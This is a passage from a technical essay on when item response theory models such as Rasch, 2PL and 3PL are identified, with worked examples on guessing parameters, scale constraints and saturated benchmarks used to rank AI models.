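(θᵢ − bⱼ)ȧⱼ + aⱼ(θ̇ᵢ − ḃⱼ) = 0 for every i and j.

The first agent's ability is zero and cannot move, so that agent's equations give ḃⱼ = −bⱼȧⱼ/aⱼ. Substituting this into another agent's equation gives θᵢȧⱼ + aⱼθ̇ᵢ = 0. For any agent whose ability is not zero, it follows that

ȧⱼ/aⱼ = −θ̇ᵢ/θᵢ

The right side is the same for every item, so all discriminations must change by the same percentage, while abilities and difficulties change by the opposite percentage. The stretch is the only possible change, so if no discrimination is zero and the abilities are not all equal, the information matrix has exactly one null direction and rank 2M + N − 2.

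Subtracting the rank from the number of cells gives (N − 2)(M − 1) restrictions on the 2PL that data could refute. With two agents there are none, and the 2PL can reproduce any table in which the agents differ on every item, if discriminations may be negative. Testing it therefore requires at least three agents. The Rasch model has (N − 1)(M − 1) restrictions, so two agents and two items are enough to test it.

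### Items that do not separate agents

An item with zero discrimination has no identified difficulty, and Suzuki and colleagues show that each such item lowers the rank by one. If L items have nonzero discrimination and the abilities are not all equal, the rank is M + L + N − 2. The extra null directions involve only the difficulties of the zero-discrimination items, so ability comparisons remain identified as long as at least one item has nonzero discrimination.

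A discrimination estimate of exactly zero is less troublesome than a small positive one. If nearly every agent passes an item, with log-odds of about 4.6 (a 99% pass rate), an estimated discrimination of 0.01 puts the item's difficulty near −460, while an estimate of 0.001 puts it near −4,600. The two response curves are almost identical within the usual range of abilities, so they fit the data almost equally well.

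*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* reports both problems in MMLU. Of 14,042 questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero and so no defined difficulty. Among the rest, a few questions with discrimination near zero dominated the average error of the difficulty estimates.

The breakdown by subject suggests that the 3,697 flat items are not a sign of a saturated benchmark, one that has become too easy to separate the best agents. High school mathematics had 121 flat items out of 270, while high school government and politics had only 5 out of 193. Mathematics was among the hardest subjects for these models, with a median difficulty 2.3 standard deviations above the average ability, so many of its items were probably flat because the models were too weak. The fit also barred negative discriminations, so it would have set the discrimination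 to zero for any item on which stronger models did worse. Most of the data came from an archived leaderboard, and the results for current models may be quite different.

Other studies measure ceiling effects more directly. *MMGist* reports that 49.7% of its items had average accuracy above 90%. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 questions correctly, and none answered another 5 correctly, so 36.5% of the benchmark did not separate any two models. On a further 72 questions, a single model differed from the other eleven. Each of these questions separates 11 of the 66 pairs of models, while a question that half the models answer correctly separates 36.

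Very easy items do not lower the formal rank as long as their success probabilities stay below 1, but they carry little information. On an item with discrimination 1 and difficulty −5, agents of ability 0 and 1 have success rates of 99.3% and 99.8%. On an item with the same discrimination and difficulty 0.5, the rates are 38% and 62%. For the weaker agent, p(1 − p) is 0.0066 on the easy item and 0.235 on the harder one, so an evaluator would need about 35 times as many repetitions of the easy item to estimate its log-odds equally well. If every run succeeds, the estimated log-odds are infinite and no finite difficulty fits best.

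### Agents that are all equally able

In the other degenerate case, all agents have the same ability. If at least one item has nonzero discrimination, the rank falls to M + N − 1, minus one for each item with zero discrimination and a difficulty equal to the common ability. The results still determine each item's pass rate and show that the agents are equal. But they can't separate an item's discrimination from its difficulty, because the stretch no longer has to be the same for every item.

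For example, suppose every agent has ability 0 and passes an item 88% of the time. The item could have discrimination 1 and difficulty −2, or discrimination 4 and difficulty −0.5, since both give log-odds of 2. A weaker agent, with ability −1, would pass 73% of the time under the first pair of values and 12% under the second. Testing the weaker agent would therefore help tell the two pairs apart, while more runs of the original agents would not.

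Leading models on a saturated benchmark may come close to this case. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. Their saturation index approaches 1 as the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores becomes small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

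The top models may still have differed in ability on the 29 benchmarks. To keep large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, which greatly enlarges the standard errors. If the first and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions, for example, the index is about 0.82, but it would be nearly zero with the ordinary standard error. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ordering of the benchmarks was similar (rank correlation 0.92).

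An evaluator can restore the spread in ability by including older, weaker models in the fit. The estimated discriminations then depend largely on those models, and the evaluator has to assume that the same item response curves describe the leading models.

Degenerate cases also affect the choice between models. The Bayesian information criterion, a common score for choosing among models, penalizes a model for each parameter. With three agents, two items and one ability set to zero, the 2PL has six parameters, but Suzuki and colleagues show that its effective number is five. If one item is flat, meaning it has zero discrimination, the effective number falls to four. The ordinary criterion therefore penalizes the 2PL too heavily, especially on a benchmark with many flat items. Their calculation assumes that the whole response matrix is repeated, so it doesn't directly cover a leaderboard that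 grows by adding agents.

### Choosing an origin and a unit

For the Rasch model, any one of the usual constraints on the origin, such as making the difficulties sum to zero, is enough to fix the scale. The 2PL also needs a constraint on the unit and a rule about sign. The table applies four common choices of constraints to agents A, B and C, with positive discriminations throughout.

| Constraints | Abilities of A, B, C | Difficulties | Discriminations | C's lead over B |
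|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| A has ability 0 and C has ability 1 | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 3, 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | −0.27, 0.53 | 1.25, 0.62 | 1.60 |
| Difficulties sum to 0 and discriminations multiply to 1 | −1.06, −0.35, 1.06 | −0.35, 0.35 | 1.41, 0.71 | 1.41 |

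C's lead over B ranges from 0.67 to 2, but it is twice B's lead over A in every row. The log-odds gap between C and B is also the same in every row, at 2 on item 1 and 1 on item 2. Published scales for AI systems, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, need constraints of the same kind.

An evaluator can impose the constraints during the fit or transform the results afterwards. Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues (2021) compared several such strategies in *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models*. They found that the choice of constraints and parameterization could change the efficiency of a Bayesian sampler by an order of magnitude, even though the target of the computation was the same in each case.

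The constraints also differ in what the reported numbers depend on. If the abilities must have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding a new agent changes every agent's score. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* standardized abilities separately within each MMLU subject, so its scores in abstract algebra and world religions are not on a common scale.

Fixing the product of the discriminations is impossible if any of them is zero, and it works poorly if one is nearly zero. Suppose we add a third item with an estimated discrimination of 0.001 to the example. If a slightly different dataset gave 0.0001 instead, every reported gap between abilities would shrink by a factor of 2.15, even though the item provides almost no information about the agents.

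Standard errors also depend on the constraint. If A's ability is fixed at zero, its standard error is also zero, but this doesn't show that the evaluator knows A's ability precisely. The uncertainty about A is now part of the uncertainty in the reported abilities of B and C. Comparing standard errors is safer for an identified quantity, such as a log-odds gap on a given item.

Two constraints are not always enough to fix the origin and unit of the scale. Setting both the mean ability and the mean difficulty to zero fixes the origin twice and leaves the unit free. It also assumes that the two means are equal, which is false in the example, where the mean ability is 1/3 and the mean difficulty is 1/2.

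### A rank test for a fitted model

An evaluator can check a set of constraints numerically, starting by building the Jacobian of the log-odds. For agent i on item j, the derivative of the log-odds is θᵢ − bⱼ with respect to the item's discrimination, −aⱼ with respect to its difficulty, and aⱼ with respect to the agent's ability. All other derivatives are zero. In the example, B already has ability zero, so we can fix it at zero and leave its column out of the Jacobian.

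| Log-odds | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Ability of A | Ability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, item 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, item 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, item 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, item 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, item 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second step is to compute the rank, which any numerical software can do. Here it is 5, in agreement with 2M + N − 2, so one of the six directions carries no information. A singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how strongly they affect the log-odds, finds that direction. Up to a constant factor it is

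(1, 0.5, 0, −1, 1, −2)

Multiplying any row of the table by these numbers and adding the products gives zero. For C on item 2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The direction reverses the stretch: it raises both discriminations by the same proportion and moves A, C and item 2 towards B. A step of 0.01 along this direction changes A's log-odds on item 1 from −1 to −0.9999.

To test a further constraint, the evaluator adds its derivatives as a new row. Fixing a₁ = 1 adds the row (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and raises the rank to 6, so the parameters are locally identified. Fixing b₁ = 0 adds (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), but the rank stays at 5 because B and item 1 are both at zero, and stretching the scale does not move zero.

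The evaluator can also use the null direction to check whether a particular comparison is identified, by multiplying each of the comparison's derivatives by the corresponding entry of the null direction and adding the products. If the sum is nonzero, the comparison is not identified. C's lead over B is not identified, because its sum is −2. The log-odds gap between C and B on item 1 is a₁ times that lead. Its derivatives are 2 for a₁ and 1 for C's ability, so its sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

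For a real fit, it helps to run the test both at random parameter values and at the estimates. Random values almost always avoid the degenerate cases, so they give the rank that the model and the design normally allow. If the rank is lower at the estimates, the likely causes are flat items or equal abilities. The same procedure works with missing cells if the evaluator leaves out their rows, and with guessing parameters if the evaluator adds columns for them.

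Because of rounding error, computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so the evaluator should look for a sharp drop in their size. Values that are small but clearly above rounding error indicate weak identification. Multiplying each row by √(p(1 − p)) before computing them makes the test account for how little information very easy and very hard items provide. The ridge in *CurveShift* was a weak direction rather than a strict null direction because newer models were usually, but not always, more able.

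The rank test is local, so it cannot detect the reflection. In the example, fixing a₁ = 1 gives full rank and also settles the sign. Fixing the standard deviation of the abilities at 1 gives full rank too, but leaves both mirror images possible, so the evaluator still has to specify which end of the scale represents higher ability.

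## What changes when agents can guess?

In both the Rasch model and the 2PL, a weak enough agent almost always fails. This is wrong for multiple-choice questions, because an agent that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time. Suppose two agents have abilities 0 and 1.39. Without guessing, their log-odds differ by 1.39 on every Rasch item. If guesses succeed 25% of the time, the difference shrinks to 1.10 on an item of difficulty 0.69, which the agents pass 50% and 75% of the time. On an item of difficulty 3.69, which they pass 27% and 32% of the time, the difference is only 0.24.

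Adding a guessing parameter c for each item corrects this misfit. But changes in ability and difficulty can offset a change in c, sometimes even after the origin and unit of the scale are fixed.

### A constant that moves between luck and ability

The simplest case is the Rasch model with a separate guessing parameter for each item, which psychometricians call the 1PL-G. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, found its extra freedom by replacing each parameter with its exponential. Write t = exp(θ) for the agent and B = exp(b) for the item. The logistic part of the model is then t/(t + B), and the success probability is

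P = c + (1 − c) t/(t + B) = (t + cB)/(t + B)

With D = cB, this becomes

P = (t + D)/(t + B)

Now add a constant r to every agent's t and subtract it from every item's B and D. Both the numerator and the denominator stay the same, so every success probability does too. In the original parameters, the new values are

θ′ = log(exp(θ) + r),  b′ = log(exp(b) − r),  c′ = (cB − r)/(B − r)

The constant r must keep every t positive and every D at or above zero, so it must be greater than minus the smallest t and at most the smallest D.

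For example, suppose three agents have t = 1, 2 and 4, and an item has B = 2 and c = 0.25, so D = 0.5. Then r can be any number greater than −1 and at most 0.5.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 2, 4 | 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 0.1, 1.1, 3.1 |
| Abilities | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0.41, 0.92, 1.50 | −2.30, 0.10, 1.13 |
| Gap between weak and middle agent | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| Gap between middle and strong agent | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
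| Difficulty | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Guessing parameter | 0.25 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Pass probabilities | 50%, 62.5%, 75% | 50%, 62.5%, 75% | 50%, 62.5%, 75% |

The three columns show different ways the middle agent could pass 62.5% of the time, and no number of repeated runs can distinguish them. In the first, the agent knows the answer half the time and is right on 25% of its guesses. In the second, it knows the answer 62.5% of the time and never guesses correctly. In the third, it knows the answer 27.5% of the time and is right on 48% of its guesses.

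The agents stay in the same order, because adding a constant to every t doesn't affect their order, but the relative size of the gaps between them changes. The two gaps are equal in the first column, the second gap is larger in the middle column, and the first gap is more than twice the second in the last column. The weak agent's ability changes most, and it falls without limit as r approaches −1. Maris and Bechger also point out that an agent's ability may be above an item's difficulty in one solution and below it in another. The middle agent's ability equals the difficulty in the first column, is above it in the second and is below it in the third.

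Something more than order does survive. Rearranging the formula for P gives

1/(1 − P) = (t + B)/(B − D)

so the reciprocal of an agent's failure rate is a straight line in t. In the example, the reciprocals are 2, 2.67 and 4, and the second gap between them is twice the first. The same is true of t in every column. Any solution must reproduce these ratios, which means that the only possible changes to t are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one. The multiplication is the ordinary shift of the ability scale. In the 1PL-G, then, "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C" has empirical content if the leads are differences in exp(θ), but not if they are differences in θ.

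### Guessing or selection?

Maris and Bechger show why this matters in practice with two fictional psychometricians, George and Frederick. An earlier analysis of a test used the Rasch model with normally distributed abilities, and it predicted more very low scores than the students received. George and Frederick each find a model that fits the data perfectly. George keeps the Rasch model but drops the normal distribution, and concludes that the weakest students never took the test. Frederick keeps the normal distribution, adds guessing parameters and concludes that students guess.

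Setting r = 1 turns Frederick's model into George's. In Frederick's model, a student with t = 1 has a two-thirds chance of passing an item with B = 2 and c = 0.5. The chance is the same in George's model, where the student has t = 2, the item has B = 1, and nobody guesses.

But George can remove all guessing only because D happens to be the same for every item in Frederick's model, which means harder items have lower guessing parameters. In general, r can't exceed the smallest D. Suppose we add a second item to the table, with B = 4 and c = 0.25, so that D = 1. Setting r = 0.5 removes guessing from the first item but leaves the second with c = 0.14. If the 1PL-G is true and the values of D differ, we can tell from the data that agents guess on some items, but not how much.

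Maris and Bechger suggest settling the dispute by collecting different data. If students may answer "don't know", Frederick can predict how often they will do so, while George would struggle to explain those responses. This assumes that students who would otherwise have guessed will choose "don't know" instead. An evaluator of language models would have to check that assumption, since how often a model abstains probably depends on the instructions and the penalty for a wrong answer.

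### One item that nobody can guess

San Martín and colleagues prove that fixing one item's difficulty b and guessing parameter c at zero identifies the fixed-effects 1PL-G if at least two agents have different success probabilities on every item. That item then has B = 1 and D = 0, so its success probability is t/(t + 1) and each agent's t is its odds of passing the item. Every other item has two unknowns, B and D, and the straight line above gives both from the results of two agents.

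Fixing the difficulty only sets the origin of the scale. Setting the guessing parameter to zero is the added constraint, and it assumes that agents can't get the item right by guessing. San Martín and colleagues credit the psychometrician Paul De Boeck with the idea of making this true by including a question that asks for a written answer instead of offering options.

An unguessable item can be of any difficulty. Suppose the three agents also take an open question with B = 2. They will pass it 33%, 50% and 67% of the time if the first column of the table is right, and 43%, 56% and 69% of the time if the second is. The open question therefore distinguishes two solutions that the multiple-choice item could not distinguish.

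The model is also identified if two items have the same guessing parameter and different difficulties, even if their shared guessing value is unknown (Ogasawara, 2020). In the two-item example, both guessing parameters are 0.25 when r = 0. They become 0 and 0.14 when r = 0.5, and 0.48 and 0.39 when r = −0.9. They are equal only when r = 0, because any other value of r changes the easier item's parameter more.

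For the random-effects 1PL-G, where abilities are drawn from a distribution of known shape, San Martín and colleagues require at least three items, one guessing parameter fixed at zero, and a constraint on the origin. If all items share one guessing parameter, its value does not have to be fixed. But the parameter may mean something different in this model than in a fixed-effects one. *The Use of an Identifiability-Based Strategy for the Interpretation of Parameters* (Fariña, González and San Martín, 2019) shows that its interpretation depends on whether the model treats abilities as fixed or random.

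### The dispute over the full 3PL

The 3PL lets discriminations differ between items. For decades, psychometricians generally believed that this model was identified once its origin and unit were set. In 2015, van der Linden and Barrett described the question as open, and San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx argued in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* that the item parameters are not identified and have no consistent estimators.

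San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx soon corrected the theorem in an *Erratum* (2015). In the corrected version, the analyst fixes the first item's discrimination at 1 and its difficulty and guessing parameters at 0. This identifies the abilities but not the parameters of the other items. The abilities are identified because each one equals the agent's log-odds of answering the first item correctly.

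In the 3PL, three agents of known and different abilities are enough to recover an item's discrimination a, difficulty b and guessing rate c, provided a is positive. Suppose one item shows that three agents have abilities θ of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and they pass another item 40%, 62.5% and 85% of the time. The reciprocals of their failure rates are 1.67, 2.67 and 6.67, so the second gap is four times the first. The 3PL makes this reciprocal a linear function of exp(aθ), which here takes the values 1, 2ᵃ and 4ᵃ. The second gap between these values is 2ᵃ times the first, so a must be 2. The slope and intercept of the line then give b = 0.69 and c = 0.25.

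Wu showed in 2016 that the fixed-effects 3PL is identified, up to the same shift and stretch as the 2PL, if there are at least four agents of different ability and two items with different discriminations. The analyst doesn't need to know any item's parameters in advance. Ogasawara later proved that these conditions are also necessary. Three agents are too few because M items give only 3M probabilities, while 3M + 1 parameters remain after fixing the origin and unit.

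Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, explain why unequal discriminations help. They separate the indeterminacy already present in the 2PL from the trade-off between guessing and the rest of the curve. To preserve that trade-off on an item of discrimination 1, an analyst must add the same constant to every agent's exp(θ). On an item of discrimination 2, the analyst must instead add the constant to exp(2θ), the square of exp(θ). These demands conflict because adding 0.5 to exp(θ) values of 1, 2 and 4 raises their squares by unequal amounts (1.25, 2.25 and 4.25). Changing the second item's discrimination can absorb the mismatch for three agents, but not for four.

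### Identified on paper

The fourth agent can make the parameters formally identifiable while adding very little information. The table below adds an agent with t = 8 to the other three and gives two sets of parameter values. The first item's discrimination is 1 in both sets, but the second item's differs between them.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 | 0.41, 0.92, 1.50, 2.14 |
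| Gaps between neighbouring agents | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.59, 0.64 |
| Item 1: a, b, c | 1, 0.69, 0.25 | 1, 0.41, 0 |
| Item 2: a, b, c | 2, 0.69, 0.25 | 2.24, 0.83, 0.17 |
| Pass rates on item 1 | 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 85% | 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 85% |
| Pass rates on item 2 | 40%, 62.5%, 85%, 95.6% | 40%, 62.5%, 85%, 95.8% |

The predictions differ only for the strongest agent on the second item, by 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator would need more than 30,000 runs of that agent on that item to reduce the standard error to half that difference. Yet the sets differ on whether agents guess on the first item and whether the agents are evenly spaced.

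The equal-discrimination case matters even though real discriminations are never exactly equal. Maris and Bechger point out that when discriminations are close enough, the likelihood may have a single highest point that software cannot reliably find. They add that analysts often take large differences in discrimination as a sign that something else is wrong with the model, such as a second ability it leaves out. An evaluator might therefore discard the items that would separate guessing from ability.

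Even large samples do not always give precise estimates of guessing parameters. Van der Linden and Barrett simulated two tests with 10,000 people each. One of the shared items was easy (b = −1.5) and had a discrimination of only 0.5. In the abler group, the standard errors for this item were 0.19 for the guessing parameter and 0.54 for the difficulty, and the errors in the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. Few people in that group were weak enough to show how often a guess succeeds.

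If all agents have the same ability, the item parameters are not even formally identified. For an agent of ability 0, an item with a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0 has a pass rate of 62%, and so does an item with a = 1, b = 1.13 and c = 0.5.

Some analysts add a fourth parameter for slips, so that even the most able agent sometimes fails. An evaluator might want this parameter when the answer key contains errors. Ogasawara showed that this four-parameter model is identified under Wu's conditions if the analyst also knows either all the guessing parameters or all the slipping parameters.

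### Does the guessing parameter stay the same between fits?

Van der Linden and Barrett list the equal-discrimination trade-off among their examples of non-identification, but their theorem in the same paper on linking separate fits of the 3PL seems to rule it out. Under the theorem, abilities, difficulties and discriminations can change by the linear formulas of the 2PL, but every guessing parameter stays the same.

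The conflict arises because the theorem assumes that each parameter's new value depends only on its old value, which excludes the trade-off. In the trade-off, the new ability and difficulty each depend only on their old values, but the new guessing parameter, c′ = (cB − r)/(B − r), also depends on the item's difficulty. Two items with c = 0.25 can therefore end up at 0 and 0.14.

In an erratum to the original paper, van der Linden and Barrett (2017) try to justify the assumption. They argue that a linking function must be reversible and must be able to leave any parameter unchanged, whatever the values of the others. They conclude that each parameter's new value cannot depend on the other parameters. But the trade-off also meets both requirements. Subtracting r reverses it, and r = 0 leaves everything unchanged, just as a stretch of 1 and a shift of 0 do in the linear formulas.

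The 2PL intercepts are a simpler counterexample. Shifting the scale changes each intercept by an amount that depends on the item's discrimination, which breaks the assumption.

Van der Linden and Barrett are still right about c when Wu's conditions hold, because r must then be zero. Their simulation meets these conditions. The shared items had discriminations of 0.5 and 1.5 and a true guessing parameter of 0.25, and both fits gave estimates between 0.17 and 0.30. An evaluator has to check how two separate fits of the 1PL-G each fixed the guessing parameters before joining their scales. If the fits used different values of r, no linear formula will convert abilities from one scale to the other.

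### Choosing a guessing parameter for a benchmark

The simplest choice for a multiple-choice benchmark is to fix the guessing parameter c at one over the number of options. San Martín and colleagues list this as one of three common approaches, along with estimating a single value for all items and estimating a separate value for each. Once an evaluator fixes every c, the only remaining indeterminacies are those of the Rasch model or the 2PL.

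This choice assumes that an agent that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option. An agent that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly about half the time. One that falls for a tempting wrong option, refuses to answer or replies in a format the grader can't read will succeed less than a quarter of the time. These rates may differ between agents, but the model allows only one guessing rate per item.

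The choice of c can matter a great deal for weak agents. In the table of three agents, c = 0.25 puts the weak agent 0.69 behind the middle one. If two of the options are so implausible that c is really about 0.48, the gap grows to 2.40.

Data can sometimes refute the fixed value. The guessing parameter cannot exceed the weakest agent's success probability, so an agent that reliably passes a four-option question only 15% of the time shows that 0.25 is too high. With several items of different difficulty, there may also be no single r that makes every guessing parameter equal to 0.25. With only one item, any value below the weakest agent's pass rate fits equally well. It therefore helps to include a few very weak models, provided they fail for lack of ability and not because of formatting.

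Estimating one common c avoids choosing its value but still assumes that all items are equally easy to guess, which may not hold even when they have the same number of options. *Maximization of Some Types of Information for Unidentified Item Response Models* (Ogasawara, 2021) instead picks the solution that maximizes a measure of statistical information, such as Fisher information. This gives a unique solution in some cases, but a maximum may not exist for the logistic model with guessing. Even when one exists, the rule is a convention and provides no evidence about how often agents guess.

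Open questions provide such evidence. A benchmark could ask for an exact number or a machine-checkable proof alongside its multiple-choice questions. In the 1PL-G, one open question is enough in principle, though several would reduce the sampling error and let the evaluator check whether they agree. The evaluator must still assume that open and multiple-choice questions measure the same ability and, in the 1PL-G, that they have the same discrimination. San Martín and colleagues note that the presence of an unguessable item is an assumption that cannot be tested with the model. If some agents are unusually bad at producing answers without seeing the options, fitting the model may underestimate their ability and overstate the role of luck in their multiple-choice successes.

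## Does it help to treat the agents as a sample from a population?

In most of the results so far, each agent's ability is an unknown constant, so every new agent adds a parameter. Psychometricians more often treat abilities as random draws from a population. For a test with 5,000 examinees, they then estimate one population distribution instead of 5,000 separate abilities. This solves a problem for human tests, which usually have many examinees and few items, but it helps much less with AI evaluations, which often have few agents and thousands of items.

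### From separate abilities to a distribution

San Martín and colleagues distinguish three specifications, which differ in what the likelihood contains.

| Specification | Each ability is | Unknowns in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | A constant | Item parameters and every ability |
| Random effects, known shape | A draw from, say, a normal distribution | Item parameters, and the mean and spread of the distribution |
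| Random effects, unknown shape | A draw from an unspecified distribution | Item parameters and the whole distribution |

With random effects, the probability of one agent's answers x₁, …, x_M is an average over all the abilities the agent might have:

P(x) = ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1−xⱼ) g(θ) dθ

Here Pⱼ(θ) is the success probability on item j, and g(θ) describes how common each ability is. The earlier figure of 39.5% for passing two Rasch items was such an average over two equal groups with abilities 2 and −2, calculated as ½ × 0.881² + ½ × 0.119².

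Marginal maximum likelihood chooses the item parameters that maximize the product of these averages over all agents. The usual algorithm alternates between calculating how probable each ability is for each agent, given the current item parameters, and using those probabilities to re-estimate the item parameters. Afterwards, it estimates each agent's ability by combining the agent's answers with the fitted population.

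The choice of population can matter a great deal at that last stage. Suppose an agent passes all five Rasch items on a test, each with difficulty 0. If we treat its ability as an unknown constant, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. If we treat its ability as a draw from a normal population with mean 0, the most probable value is 1.18 when the population's standard deviation is 1 and 2.13 when it is 2.

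In the 2PL, assuming a standard normal population fixes the origin and unit of the scale, because a shift would move the mean away from 0 and a stretch would change the standard deviation from 1. The normal curve is symmetric, so the scale can still be reversed, and the analyst needs a rule about the sign of the discriminations.

In the Rasch model, assuming standard normal abilities is more than a convention. Setting every discrimination to 1 already fixes the unit, so the standard deviation of the agents' abilities can be estimated from data. If abilities were standard normal, agents would pass both items in the example 29.3% of the time, not 39.5%. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) therefore leaves the standard deviation free when fitting the Rasch model.

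*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Rasch abilities of language models as usually following a standard normal distribution. On the Civil Comments dataset, the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with their average scores and gave the same ranking. This agreement isn't evidence that abilities are normally distributed, because Rasch estimates on a shared test rise with the total score whatever the shape of the population.

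### Why identification does not carry over

San Martín and colleagues report that, contrary to what some psychometricians conjectured, a model identified with fixed effects is not always identified with random effects, and that the Rasch model is itself a counterexample. This is because in a fixed-effects model the distribution of the responses gives each agent's success probability on each item, while in a random-effects model it gives only how often each pattern of answers occurs in the population.

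With fixed effects, three agents of different ability are enough to identify a two-item 2PL up to a shift and a stretch of the ability scale, as long as both items separate agents. If abilities instead follow a standard normal distribution, the data provide only the probabilities of the four possible answer patterns. These add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers, which can't determine the items' four parameters. Testing more agents would only measure the same three numbers more precisely.

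Leaving the shape of the population unspecified creates another trade-off, between the population and the items. The table compares two populations, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose agents answer two identical items of difficulty 0.

| | Two clusters | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Half at −1, half at 1 | Standard normal |
| Discrimination of both items | 2 | 3.37 |
| Pass both items | 39.5% | 39.5% |
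| Pass only the first | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Pass only the second | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Pass neither | 39.5% | 39.5% |

An analyst who assumes a normal population will conclude that the items are much steeper than an analyst who assumes two clusters will. Testing more items can show which assumption is right, but testing more agents can't. If agents take four such items, 6.6% of the clustered population will pass exactly two, compared with 11.2% of the normal one.

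The Rasch model partly avoids this problem. Among agents of any given ability that pass exactly one of two items, the odds of having passed item 1 rather than item 2 are exp(b₂ − b₁). Ability cancels out, so the difference between the two difficulties is identified whatever the distribution of ability in the population. With a finite number of items, though, the full distribution of ability is still not identified.

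### Almost identified

Cui and Xu study the case where both the discriminations and the population are unknown. They fix the mean of the abilities at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 but leave the shape of the distribution open. Their first theorem shows that the item parameters are then unidentified for almost all parameter values, however many items the test has. In these cases, any item parameters close enough to the true ones give exactly the same response distribution when combined with a suitably altered population.

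If the population is standard normal and one item is made slightly easier, the probabilities of the answer patterns change. Reshaping the population between −1 and 1, by making some abilities slightly more common and others slightly rarer, can undo this change. A test with p items has a finite number of patterns, 2ᵖ, and the density can be adjusted in infinitely many ways, which gives enough freedom to restore every pattern's probability. Cui and Xu multiply the original density by one plus a small correction, which they find by solving a set of linear equations. If the change to the item is small enough, the new density stays positive everywhere.

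The correction can also preserve the mean, standard deviation, skewness and any other finite list of moments, so an analyst can't restore exact identification by fixing a few more summary statistics.

"Almost any" means the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space. Cui and Xu mention flat items and identical items as examples. Rasch items are also exceptions, because their equal discriminations create the cancellation in the odds above.

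Their second theorem limits how far apart the equivalent solutions can be. Take any two solutions that give the same response distribution. Add the largest difference between their item intercepts to the largest difference between their products of two discriminations. Once p is large enough, the total is at most

C exp(−c(log p)²)

where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on p. This shrinks faster than 1/p, 1/p² or any other power of 1/p. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, but with both set to 1 as an illustration, the bound would be 0.005 for 10 items and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100.

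The bound requires a smooth link function such as the logistic, item parameters within fixed limits, and discriminations that do not approach zero as the test grows. Extreme abilities must also be rare, although the ability distribution may be skewed or have several peaks.

The ambiguity shrinks because, on a long test, we can infer each agent's ability from its other answers. To study one item, we can group agents by their answers to the remaining items. When there are many remaining items, the agents in each group have nearly the same ability, so the group's pass rate on the studied item is close to the value of the item's response curve at that ability. Changing the shape of the population can then do little to mask a change in the item. Most of the proof consists of controlling the small variation in ability that remains within each group.

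Cui and Xu also measured the ambiguity numerically. They drew discriminations between 0.5 and 1.5 and looked for the largest proportion by which they could raise them all while some permitted population could still reproduce the original response distribution. With six items, the limit was about one part in 10³⁴. They checked only three directions of change, so the largest possible ambiguity might be greater. The ambiguity they found was greater when the items measured three abilities instead of one.

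Exact non-identification of the item parameters is unlikely to matter in practice for a test with many items. On a short test, weak identification is also a risk. For this reason, Lee held the discriminations equal when estimating the shape of the population from tests scored right or wrong.

The population is harder to recover than the items. Cui and Xu's bound on the ambiguity in its shape shrinks only as 1/√p, where p is the number of items, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many items. A long test is still enough to estimate population averages, such as the expected pass rate on a new item.

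These guarantees apply only to methods whose estimates converge to a solution that reproduces the true response distribution. A fit that assumes a normal population may not reproduce that distribution if the population is not normal. Cui and Xu note that the estimates may then converge to something other than the true item parameters, even as the number of items grows.

Estimated trait distributions are often non-normal for human tests. Lee fitted 504 datasets from 273 studies twice, once assuming a normal population distribution and once allowing a flexible one. In more than half of the datasets, the share of people below some point on the scale differed by at least 10 percentage points between the two fits, and in nearly a fifth it differed by at least 20. Reliability usually changed little when Lee held the item estimates fixed, but it changed more in some datasets when everything was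 refitted. Because a finite test does not identify the population distribution exactly, Lee treats these differences as a measure of how much the normality assumption matters, not as errors relative to a known truth.

### What population do AI systems come from?

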